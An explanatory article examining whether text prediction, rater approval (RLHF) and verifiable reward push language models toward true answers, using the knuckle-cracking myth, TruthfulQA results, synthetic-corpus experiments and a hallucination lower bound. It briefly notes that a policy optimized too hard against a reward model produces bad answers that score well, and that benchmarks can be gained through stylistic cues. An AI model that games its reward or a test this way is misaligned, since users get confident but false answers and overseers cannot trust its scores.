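# Which AI training objectives are aimed at truth: text prediction, rater approval and verifiable reward

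## Three training signals and four senses of "aimed at truth"

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model produces an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts these to increase a measured quantity called the training objective. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude to find things out, and these chatbots go through several kinds of training in sequence, each with its own objective. None of these objectives has a term for truth in its formula, but some may still favour true statements over false ones. Whether that makes them "aimed at truth" depends on what the phrase means.

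### How developers train a language model

Training starts with text prediction. Developers split a very large collection of web pages, books, code and other writing into tokens, and train the model to give high probability to each token that actually comes next. Nobody labels anything as right or wrong. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush's name, then ran on into the governor of Florida, an executive order and the position of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tulu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1, answered in two tidy sentences. Both named the right president, and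 the later training mostly changed the text around that fact.

That later training is called post-training. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is still text prediction, but on chosen answers. People or other models write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model trains on those answers. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of the mechanics of post-training, writes the objective as the sum of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over all pairs of a prompt $x$ and a chosen answer $y$. Here $\pi$ is the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt.

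The second training signal is rater approval. Raters compare several answers to one prompt and say which they prefer. Since people cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how well raters would like an answer. They then adjust the policy so that its own answers get high predicted ratings. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is the general method of trying outputs and making the well-rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose approach later models followed, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Another language model can also replace the human raters. This is cheaper, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the new model may inherit the biases of the model that rates its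 answers.

Verifiable reward keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the reward model with a checker, such as an answer key, a set of unit tests (small programs that test other programs), or a proof checker. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave the method its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) summarizes post-training as imitation teaching form, preference tuning teaching taste and verifiable reward teaching judgment. "Judgment" is too strong a word, because a checker passes any output that meets the conditions its author wrote into it.

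The order of the training stages varies. Tulu 3 was trained on about a million imitation examples, then about a million pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a fully open family of models, describes the same sequence for the family's main assistants, and also a branch in which reinforcement learning starts straight from the base model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers of commercial systems rarely go through the sequence just once; they keep updating the preference data and the reward models. For DeepSeek R1, the model that made verifiable reward famous, Lambert counts 147,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning against 2.8 million for text prediction, and reinforcement learning's share has grown since.

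### One question under three objectives

Suppose a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The evidence says no. *Knuckle cracking and hand osteoarthritis* (2011) examined 215 people aged 50 to 89 who had had a hand X-ray, and reported osteoarthritis in 18.1% of those who cracked their knuckles and 21.5% of those who did not, a gap well within chance. Only about a fifth of the 215 were crackers, so that study alone could not exclude a small effect. But *Does knuckle popping lead to arthritis?* (2016), an evidence summary for family doctors, drew on several studies and also found no association, even over decades of the habit. (Forcing a knuckle can injure the soft tissue around it.)

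The myth is popular anyway. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) includes the question in a test of 817 that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. GPT-3, an OpenAI model, answered, "If you crack your knuckles a lot, you may develop arthritis."

Three possible answers are "No, studies have found no link", "Yes, it can give you arthritis" and "I don't know". Their scores and frequencies below are invented.

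Text prediction takes in existing text and scores the probability that the model gave to each token of it. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) write the quantity to maximise as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1}; \theta)$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The logarithm of a probability is zero at best and falls without limit as the probability shrinks, so the model's score suffers badly when a token turns up that it had rated as very unlikely. Adding the logs of the tokens gives the log-probability of the whole answer, which means that one can treat each answer as a single unit.

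Suppose the question occurs 100 times in the training text, in contexts that give no further clue to the answer that follows. The myth follows in 55 places, the true answer in 40 and "I don't know" in 5. The best-scoring model gives these answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, each occurrence of the myth contributes −0.60 to the score, each true answer −0.92 and each "I don't know" −3.00, for an average of −0.85. A model that puts 0.90 on the true answer and 0.05 on each of the others averages −1.84, because it gives a low probability to the answer that occurs most often. Training would push that model towards the myth. The scores would be the same if knuckle cracking did cause arthritis, as long as people wrote the same things.

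The text-prediction objective scores the probabilities the model assigns to other people's words, not anything the model itself says. In both kinds of reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer, and the reward applies to the answer as a whole.

For rater approval, the input is a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ that the policy has generated, and the reward model supplies a score $r(x,y)$. The objective, in the form that Lambert gives, is

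$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model at the start of this stage. The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Developers want the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people like, and optimizing the policy too hard against it produces bad answers that score well.

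The same formula can favor the truth or the myth on the knuckle question, depending on whose approval it rewards. Suppose the raters believe the myth, and the reward model accordingly gives the true answer 0.6, the myth 1.4 and "I don't know" −0.8. Other raters look the matter up, and a reward model trained on their choices gives the same answers 1.5, −1.0 and 0.2. Let the reference model still have the probabilities from text prediction, and let $\beta$ be 0.2. A policy that always gave the true answer would incur a penalty of 0.2 × 0.92, or 0.18. The penalty would be 0.12 for always giving the myth and 0.60 for always saying "I don't know". After the penalty is subtracted, the myth scores 1.28 and the truth 0.42 with the credulous raters. With the careful raters, the truth scores 1.32 and the myth −1.12. The penalty for admitting ignorance is five times the penalty for repeating the myth,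 purely because few people wrote "I don't know" in the training text.

Verifiable reward takes in a prompt together with something to check against, such as a reference answer $a$. The checker $V$ compares the policy's answer with it, and the objective is the expected result:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,a),\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[V(y,a)\right], \qquad V(y,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

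If the key for the knuckle question is "no", the true answer gets 1 and the other two get 0. If the key's author believed the myth, the myth gets the 1. Some versions keep the penalty for moving away from the starting model, as *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) does in its analysis; Dong and colleagues set it to zero in their experiments. When the key is "no" and there is no penalty, the myth and "I don't know" tie. With the same penalty as before, always giving the myth nets −0.12 and always saying "I don't know" nets −0.60, so the confident falsehood scores higher than the admission of ignorance.

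| Answer (all scores invented) | Text prediction, log-probability | Rater approval, raters believe the myth | Rater approval, raters look it up | Verifiable reward, key says "no", no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, studies have found no link" | −0.92 | 0.42 | 1.32 | 1 |
| "Yes, it can give you arthritis" | −0.60 | 1.28 | −1.12 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −3.00 | −1.40 | −0.40 | 0 |

The columns are in different units, so only comparisons within a column mean anything.

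What an objective favours depends on where its score comes from. Two experiments suggest that this, rather than reinforcement learning or the long written-out reasoning that usually goes with it, explains verifiable reward's column. Dong and colleagues applied verifiable reward to text prediction. Their model writes out some reasoning, then predicts how a passage continues, and gets a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the passage and 0 otherwise. On the easiest of three sets of held-out tokens, accuracy rose to 45.1%, from 41.6% for the model they started with. The check is exact, automatic and pass/fail, but on a web page that repeats the knuckle myth, it would reward "arthritis". In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) kept the written-out reasoning but took the reward from a reward model trained on human preferences, and gained 3 to 7 points on chat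 benchmarks over ordinary RLHF.

### Treating outputs as assertions

Judging answers as true or false, as the table does, presupposes that a model's output can say something about knuckles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. One old objection to machine assertion comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who tied assertion to deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes; a language model might never decide or believe anything. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) replies that one can grant this and call the output "quasi-assertion", but that the objection by itself doesn't show that the output is an inhuman form of communication. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, similarly argues that an output can function as a claim to knowledge, and people can assess it as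 one, without attributing mental states to the system. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that current language models assert, but on different grounds. They argue that base models' outputs lack the function of describing anything, and that fine-tuned models, whose outputs may have that function, cannot be sanctioned by the people they talk to. The philosopher Marsili holds that machine outputs meet some conceptions of assertion better than others. Asking what training favours requires only a thin notion, on which an output counts as an assertion if it presents something as true, whether or not the model has beliefs or intentions. "Yes, it can give you arthritis" is an assertion in this sense, and a user who relies on it ends up with a false belief about knuckles. "I don't know" presents nothing about knuckles as true, so it needs its own row in the table.

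### Four things the phrase can mean

"This objective is aimed at truth" could be any of these claims:

1. *Intent*: the designer wants the system to give true answers.
2. *Score*: true answers get the highest expected score under the objective.
3. *Selection*: training kept the model's dispositions because they produced true answers.
4. *Reliability*: the process in fact yields mostly true answers.

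Intent is a fact about people. Score can be calculated from the formula and the source of the data or ratings. It comes in degrees, since true answers might score highest on every question or only on those where the raters know the facts. Selection is a claim about past causes. If raters look everything up but also like long answers, true answers score highest, yet a habit of writing at length may persist because raters liked the length.

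Reliability is how often a model answers truthfully, so measuring it requires a range of questions and a rule for scoring non-answers. Lin and colleagues call an answer truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. By that rule, "I don't know" is truthful, and a model that answers "No comment" to every question counts as truthful too. They therefore also measure how informative the answers are.

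A thermometer can illustrate the four senses without the complication of a mind. Its maker wants instruments that read correctly, so intent is present. If the factory inspector ships only those that agree with a reference instrument that reads two degrees high, an accurate thermometer fails, so score is absent. Once the reference is repaired, accurate instruments pass. But if three designs pass equally well and the maker keeps the one with the prettiest case, selection is absent. That design reads correctly, and correct readings got the top marks, but accuracy does not explain why she kept it over the other two. If she instead keeps a design for its accuracy, intent, score and selection are all present, but a thermometer of that design will still give the wrong room temperature if it hangs above a radiator. Reliability can also occur alone. A stage prop with 20 °C painted on its dial is right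 every day in a museum gallery that stays at 20 °C, though nobody intended that, tested for it or kept the prop because of it.

Wishful thinking is closer to the case of assertions, because its products are beliefs. Some patients believe they will recover, whatever their odds. Suppose this tendency survives in humans because hopeful people eat, move and seek treatment more, and so live longer. Then it persists because of its effect on survival, regardless of whether the beliefs are true. The hopeful beliefs are mostly true on a ward where most patients get better and mostly false in a hospice, though the tendency has the same history in both places. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* explains that Alvin Plantinga's account of warrant, the quality that turns true belief into knowledge, accordingly lists an aim at truth and a high probability of truth as separate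 conditions.

Philosophers and AI researchers already make similar distinctions, though they divide the senses differently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* reports that some take "belief aims at truth" to describe a purpose of the believer, others a function of the believer's cognitive system, and others a norm for beliefs, while minimalists deny that it has any substantial sense. Purpose and function resemble intent and selection, except that with a language model the purpose belongs to someone else rather than to the model. In 2018, DeepMind researchers distinguished what designers want (the ideal specification), the blueprint they build from (the design specification) and the resulting behaviour (the revealed specification), in terms reported by Analytics India Magazine. These cover intent, score and, loosely, reliability, but leave out selection, which is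 central to theories of function.

Arguments about language models easily shift from one sense to another. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, contrasts honest inquirers, who try to be accurate, with language models, which are optimised to predict how a text will continue. That is right about score, as the knuckle numbers illustrate. But the survey also calls the resulting answers deceptive, meaning that they systematically cause false beliefs. That is a claim about reliability, and it needs separate evidence for each question. The same objective that favours the knuckle myth also favours "Paris" after "the capital of France is", because nearly everybody who writes that sentence gets it right. In that case text prediction ranks the true answer first without any test for truth. It is harder to say whether this also counts as selection for truth. Training may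 have kept the disposition to say "Paris" because the answer was true, or only because people wrote it, and for most well-known facts the true answer has always been the one people wrote.

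## What text prediction rewards

### Matching the frequencies of the text

A model learns "Paris" and the knuckle myth in the same way, and a short calculation shows what this kind of learning favours. Fix one context, meaning all the text so far, and suppose that the corpus continues it with answer $i$ in a fraction $q_i$ of cases. If the model gives that answer probability $p_i$, its average loss (the log-probability score with the sign reversed) is

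$$L(p) = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i + \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how varied the continuations are, and the model cannot change it. The second sum is the divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. Because $\log x$ never exceeds $x - 1$, the negative of this divergence, $\sum_i q_i \log (p_i/q_i)$, is at most $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)$, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. So the divergence is never negative and is zero only when every $p_i$ equals $q_i$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the corpus's conditional frequencies, regardless of the answers' content.

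If writers give a false answer 60% of the time and the true one 40% of the time, the best model gives the falsehood a probability of 0.60, for an average loss of 0.67. A model that gave the falsehood 0.99 would have a higher loss, 1.85, so the objective rewards reproducing the split rather than favouring the majority answer. A user will then see the falsehood 60% of the time if the software draws answers in proportion to their probabilities, and every time if it always takes the most probable answer.

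Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they really hold. The log score is proper, but only for the event being scored. One weather forecaster might be scored on whether it rains tomorrow, and another on whether tomorrow's newspaper predicts rain. Both do best by giving honest probabilities, but if the newspaper predicts rain too often, the second forecaster's best forecasts will overstate the chance of rain, however much that forecaster knows about the weather. Text prediction resembles the second job because its log score rewards honest probabilities about what text comes next, not about whether that text is true.

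These frequencies depend on the context. Suppose that a third of the discussions of some question are in textbooks, where 10% of the answers are false, and the rest are on rumour forums, where 85% are false, so that 60% are false overall. The best prediction gives the falsehood a probability of 0.10 if the prompt could only come from a textbook, and 0.85 if it could only come from a forum. Most prompts are ambiguous. If a certain formal phrasing is four times as common in textbooks as on the forums, a prompt in that phrasing has a two-thirds chance of coming from a textbook, and the best prediction for the falsehood is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.10 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.85 = 0.35$. The phrasing alone has made the true answer more probable than the false one. A good prompt can therefore get more truth out of a base model, but it does so by pointing to writers who got the matter right.

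### TruthfulQA and what happened to its scores

In 2021, Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to test whether real models behave like this. They distinguished two sources of false answers. The first is failing to learn the training text well enough, as when GPT-3 answered "14812" to 1241 × 123 (the product is 152,643), and better predictors would make fewer such mistakes. The second is the training text itself, which makes some false answers probable, like the knuckle myth. A model should produce more of these "imitative falsehoods" as it gets better at prediction.

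The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would get wrong, then removed those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. Because more than half of the questions were filtered using GPT-3's answers, its scores are a poor measure of how often it was wrong in general.

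GPT-3 answered at most 58% of the questions truthfully, with a prompt that encouraged accuracy. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question reached 94%. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Changing the prompt had a large effect on the share of truthful answers but little effect on the share that were both true and informative, so the prompt encouraging accuracy seems to have worked mostly by producing more answers like "I have no comment".

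Larger models did worse. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The smallest GPT-3 answered a question about what happens if you smash a mirror by describing a mirror as a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Part of this gap exists because small models gave vague answers, which count as truthful. But the researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on those versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference, so the problem was the misconceptions rather than odd phrasing, as the frequency argument predicts.

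The trend did not last. In January 2025 the benchmark's makers reported, in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, that the most capable models now tended to score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance. Much of this came from post-training, but they noted that scores had begun to rise with size even among base models. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared 63 base models from 16 families. Across eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, TruthfulQA scores fell as scores rose on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage (correlation −0.989). Among larger models from several other families, the two scores rose together. The size at which the relation turned positive varied about sixtyfold between families, and in the Phi family, trained on curated and synthetic text, it was positive at every size.

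This does not obviously refute the frequency argument. A better predictor should get closer to the conditional frequencies, but those can favour either answer. A mid-sized model may have learned that people link broken mirrors with bad luck, while a larger one has also learned that a standalone question about a superstition often opens an article debunking it. The Phi result fits this account because curated text has different frequencies, although Phi's training differs in other ways too. Another possible explanation is that newer models trained on the questions and their answers, which have been on the web since 2021.

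The scores are also less informative than they look. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The makers responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one, but *Judging by the cover* (September 2026) reports that a classifier using six stylistic features gets 68.9% on it, also without seeing the questions. True answers open with a negation 25% of the time, compared with 6% for false ones, so a model could gain points by learning that debunkings often start with "No". It is unclear how much real models do this. When *Judging by the cover* removed the most lopsided pairs, leaving 476 of 790, the ranking of 14 models stayed much the same.

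### Scattered errors and consistent errors

TruthfulQA cannot show whether text prediction favours truth when true and false answers are equally common in the training text, because nobody knows how often each answer appears there. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) controlled these frequencies by generating the text with a program. The program produced 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the wrong solutions contain random slips, such as simplifying $6x + 15 - 4x$ to $2x + 11$. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, such as $a(b+c) = ab + c$. Krestnikov then trained models from scratch on each corpus.

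The usual way to measure a model's preference is to compare the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. Krestnikov points out that this comparison is biased. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but cannot tell which of 12 possible slips a given problem will have. It gives the correct solution 50% and each slip about 4%, so the correct solution wins every comparison, though the model has only matched the frequencies. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the program could have produced:

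$$\text{share} = \frac{c}{c + w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here $c$ is the probability the model gives to the correct solution, and $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. A model that matches the frequencies scores exactly 50%.

With random slips, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share of the probability. Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution would have suggested 77.6%. On an independently generated corpus, the share was 59.4%. Smaller models scored below 50% on the main corpus, down to 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters. Small models spread some probability over solutions that never occurred, so these low scores do not mean that they favoured errors. Even on a related corpus with no errors, where the share should have been 100%, a model of 3.5 million parameters reached only 64.1%.

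Against the consistent false rules, the correct solutions had no advantage at any size. Models favoured them in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons. Most of the shortfall from 50% came from the false solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter strings are more probable. When both solutions had the same length, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. The result was similar for real prose. In half of the Wikipedia paragraphs in the training text, every name was replaced throughout with a fixed substitute, such as "Japan" for "France" and "Tokyo" for "Paris". Models favoured the original paragraph in slightly under half of the comparisons.

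The correct solution did beat one consistent false rule, which adds a fixed number to the first product in a calculation and does the rest correctly. Its share against this rule was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and higher in smaller models. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. Consistency alone therefore does not guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the correct one.

In a further experiment, Krestnikov varied how predictable the errors were. The training text again contained one wrong answer per problem, but now a visible feature of the problem determined the error. In the easiest version, the wrong answer was the true product plus one of ten offsets, determined by the last digit of one of the numbers. Harder versions used the sum of two or three digits. The hardest used all the numbers in the problem, and no model learned it. The table below gives the shares for the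 main experiments. The models with 474 million parameters had not seen the test problems in training.

| Wrong answers in the training text | Parameters | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 86 million | 59.0% |
| One false rule per type of problem (equal lengths) | 86 million | 49.3% |
| Fixed number added to the first product | 86 million | 55.6% |
| Random slips | 474 million | 54.9% |
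| One false rule per type of problem | 474 million | 49.9% |
| Error depends on one digit | 474 million | 43.4% |
| Error depends on two digits | 474 million | 49.2% |
| Error depends on three digits | 474 million | 48.8% |
| Error depends on all the numbers | 474 million | 54.8% |

When the models could learn which error to expect, the correct answer lost its advantage. The contrast between random slips, a single rule and the one-digit version held in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct answer still had a 65.1% share against the particular error that the text contained, so it would be too strong to say that these models came to prefer the false answer. The low overall share could also mean that the models were less sure of the correct answer, and the saved data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

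Krestnikov originally suggested that models might favour truth because it compresses better. Minimising log loss is equivalent to finding the shortest encoding of the text, and correct mathematics is a compact system, whereas random slips have to be stored one by one. If compression explained the preference, a false rule that takes more information to store should do worse. Krestnikov tested this with false rules that contained 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. The comparison with a single wrong solution rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, as expected, but the share against all possible errors did not rise (55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6%, 51.3%). An experiment with several competing false rules also failed to support the idea. When the number of rules went from one to two, the comparison with a single wrong solution rose from 47% to 79%, but the share against all possible errors stayed at 48%. Krestnikov withdrew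 the claim that compression explains the preference and now treats it only as the motivation for the experiments.

An ideal predictor would score 50% in all of these experiments, so the extra nine points against random errors cannot come from what the loss rewards. They must come from how these networks learn. The networks pick up one rule that covers thousands of problems more readily than thousands of unrelated errors, so they lean towards truth only where the true answers in the text are the more regular ones.

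Scattered errors also help the truth in a simpler way that doesn't depend on any leaning. If half of the writers are right and the rest make 12 different mistakes, software that always picks the most probable answer will pick the right one. For example, when Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions, those trained on random slips solved 52.8% of new problems, and those trained on consistent false rules solved 35.5%. Misremembered dates and arithmetic slips tend to scatter, but popular myths and outdated textbook figures don't, because writers copy them from each other. Whether a model favors a copied error depends on how common the error is. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, Krestnikov's smallest model ranked the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs.

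These findings all concern small models and mostly school mathematics. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which train on text where truths and errors differ in many other ways. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case for learning truth, because the correct answers all follow from a few rules, and many other facts don't follow from any rule.

### Error-free text and facts that appear once

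Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. If the training text mentions it once or never, a model has little basis for predicting it, even when everything in the text is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that this forces calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things occur, to produce falsehoods.

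Base models largely meet this condition. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, asked models trivia and mathematics questions, drew 50 answers to each, and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A model is calibrated on this test if the largest group is right about 70% of the time on questions where its share is 70%. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. (Letting them reason first could upset this, and so could training on preferences. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) likewise describes reinforcement learning as a threat to calibration.)

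The explanation is that a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss. Suppose that on some questions 70% of its answers agree, but the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering that answer's probability on those questions would reduce the loss. Training should lead to that change, provided the model can tell from the question how its answers will be distributed. But "right" here means "matches the text". On trivia the text is mostly correct, so calibration to the text is also calibration to the facts. On the knuckle question, a model whose probability for the myth matches the myth's frequency in the text is perfectly calibrated to the text but badly wrong about knuckles. A small model can also be calibrated while knowing very little, as long as its answers vary a lot on the questions it gets wrong.

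The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible texts that contain an error. The training text follows a distribution $p$ that assigns no probability to $E$. The model has distribution $\hat p$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that $\hat p$ assigns to $E$.

Now imagine a quiz. Half of its items are drawn from the training distribution, the other half are errors picked evenly from $E$, and the task is to say which items are valid. Any language model can take this quiz by marking an item as valid when $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the fraction it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Then

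$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that lies above it.

The model can fail the quiz by accepting an error or rejecting a valid text. Each error appears in the quiz with probability $1/(2|E|)$. The model writes each error it accepts with probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as high. So the model's error rate in writing is at least double the part of its quiz error rate that comes from accepting errors.

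For rejected valid texts, let $b$ be the share of the training distribution that lies at or below the threshold. Valid texts make up half of the quiz, so rejections account for $b/2$ of it. By the definition of $\delta$, the model must put at least $b - \delta$ of its probability in this low region. The region contains at most $|V|$ valid texts, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so at least $b - \delta - |V|/|E|$ goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

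Ordinary training should make $\delta$ small, because whenever $\delta$ is not zero, a small adjustment to the model lowers the loss. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every text above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescales so that the total is still one. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss with respect to $s$ is the gap that defines $\delta$, up to sign, so if the gap is not zero, moving $s$ slightly in one direction lowers the loss. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, and the theorem allows for this model because its $\delta$ is very large. Text prediction would train the model away from that policy.

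Kalai and colleagues then apply the result to arbitrary facts. They assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of all the others, and that there is only one way to write it. Sometimes the training text answers a question with "I don't know" instead, which also counts as valid. Call the number of training examples $N$, and let the singleton rate, sr, be the fraction of them whose question gets an answer exactly once in the whole text. With at least 99% probability, any training method produces a model for which

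$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$.

Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates. Suppose the text has 100 million birthday mentions, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The second term is then 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146, so a calibrated model states a false birthday at least 18.0% of the time. The minimum is only about 8% with a million mentions, and 19.3% with 10 billion. As the text grows further, the third term approaches zero but the second stays the same, so the minimum approaches 19.5%. Kalai and colleagues leave out the second and third terms when they give the figure as "at least 20%". They also prove that some calibrated method errs barely more than 20% of the time, so a calibrated model can nearly reach the minimum.

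The 20% of facts that appear once are used to estimate how much the model has never seen, and are not themselves the ones it gets wrong. If a fifth of the mentions in a huge sample are of people mentioned only once, then about a fifth of further mentions will be of people who weren't in the sample. (Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.) For those people, the best the model can do is spread its probability over 365 dates, 364 of which are wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong. Capitals appear in the text again and again, so their singleton rate is about zero and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them.

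The theorem's bound holds even if the training text includes many examples of "I don't know". A calibrated model says "I don't know" about birthdays as often as writers do, but writers say it when they lack the information themselves, not when the model lacks it. For example, a writer who states a birthday in an obituary knows it, though the model may not.

Several assumptions are unrealistic. Real text contains errors, people ask questions in different proportions from those in the training text, and a fact can be worded in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect these departures to raise the error rate. The assumption that matters most in practice is calibration, because developers can give it up. Post-trained models need not be calibrated, and the theorem permits them to abstain whenever they are unsure. (The article blames the persistence of hallucination in such models on grading that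 rewards guesses.)

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models simple enough to control completely. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 true entries from a film database, each listing actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of entries that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false entries in the models' output rose from about 0 to about 50%. That is half the slope one might expect from the theorem, but miscalibration also rose, and the theorem's bound subtracts it.

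They then deliberately made models worse calibrated by repeating a small share of the training examples. Repeating as little as 5% cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the benefit was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups they tried. So a model can become more reliable by departing from the frequencies that text prediction rewards it for matching.

### Modelling the world and reporting it

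Some errors do disappear as prediction improves. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and it gets at least half of such cases wrong. A model that uses the whole sentence does not have this problem. This suggests a general reply to the points above, which is that predicting text very well requires representing whatever the text depends on. The next line of a ship's log depends on the weather, and the last line of a calculation depends on arithmetic. On this argument, a good enough predictor must model the world, and its model will contain the truth.

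Some evidence supports the first half of this reply. Larger models did worse on the original TruthfulQA questions but better on the trivia versions, so they were learning facts along with myths. Some studies also find signals of truth inside the networks that the output does not fully use. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) reads such signals from a model's internal units. In three models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, the signals picked out correct answers better than the model's output probabilities did. These models had already had post-training, and several of the test sets ask for the most plausible continuation rather than a true statement, so the signal may partly track plausibility. Amin reports that pushing a model's internal activity in a single "truth direction" corrected 60% of bad outputs from small models without retraining, though this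 was only a proof of concept.

The score in text prediction rewards a model for predicting what the writer would say, even when the model has represented that claim as false. Suppose a model has complete information about joints and about the people who write on rumour forums. That is enough to infer that knuckle cracking is harmless and that 85% of the answers on the forums say otherwise. On a forum page, the model's loss is lowest when it gives the myth a probability of 0.85. Its medical knowledge lowers the loss elsewhere, for instance when it predicts the results section of an X-ray study. Better knowledge of the world therefore improves the model's predictions of both true and false text.

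*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* draws a similar distinction, saying that a good score depends on background knowledge and a "truthful orientation". It reports that base models scored well below chat models with similar results on general tests of ability. One would expect this gap if text prediction supplies much of the knowledge and post-training supplies much of the orientation. The result is not conclusive, because developers may have used TruthfulQA, or questions like it, as a target in post-training.

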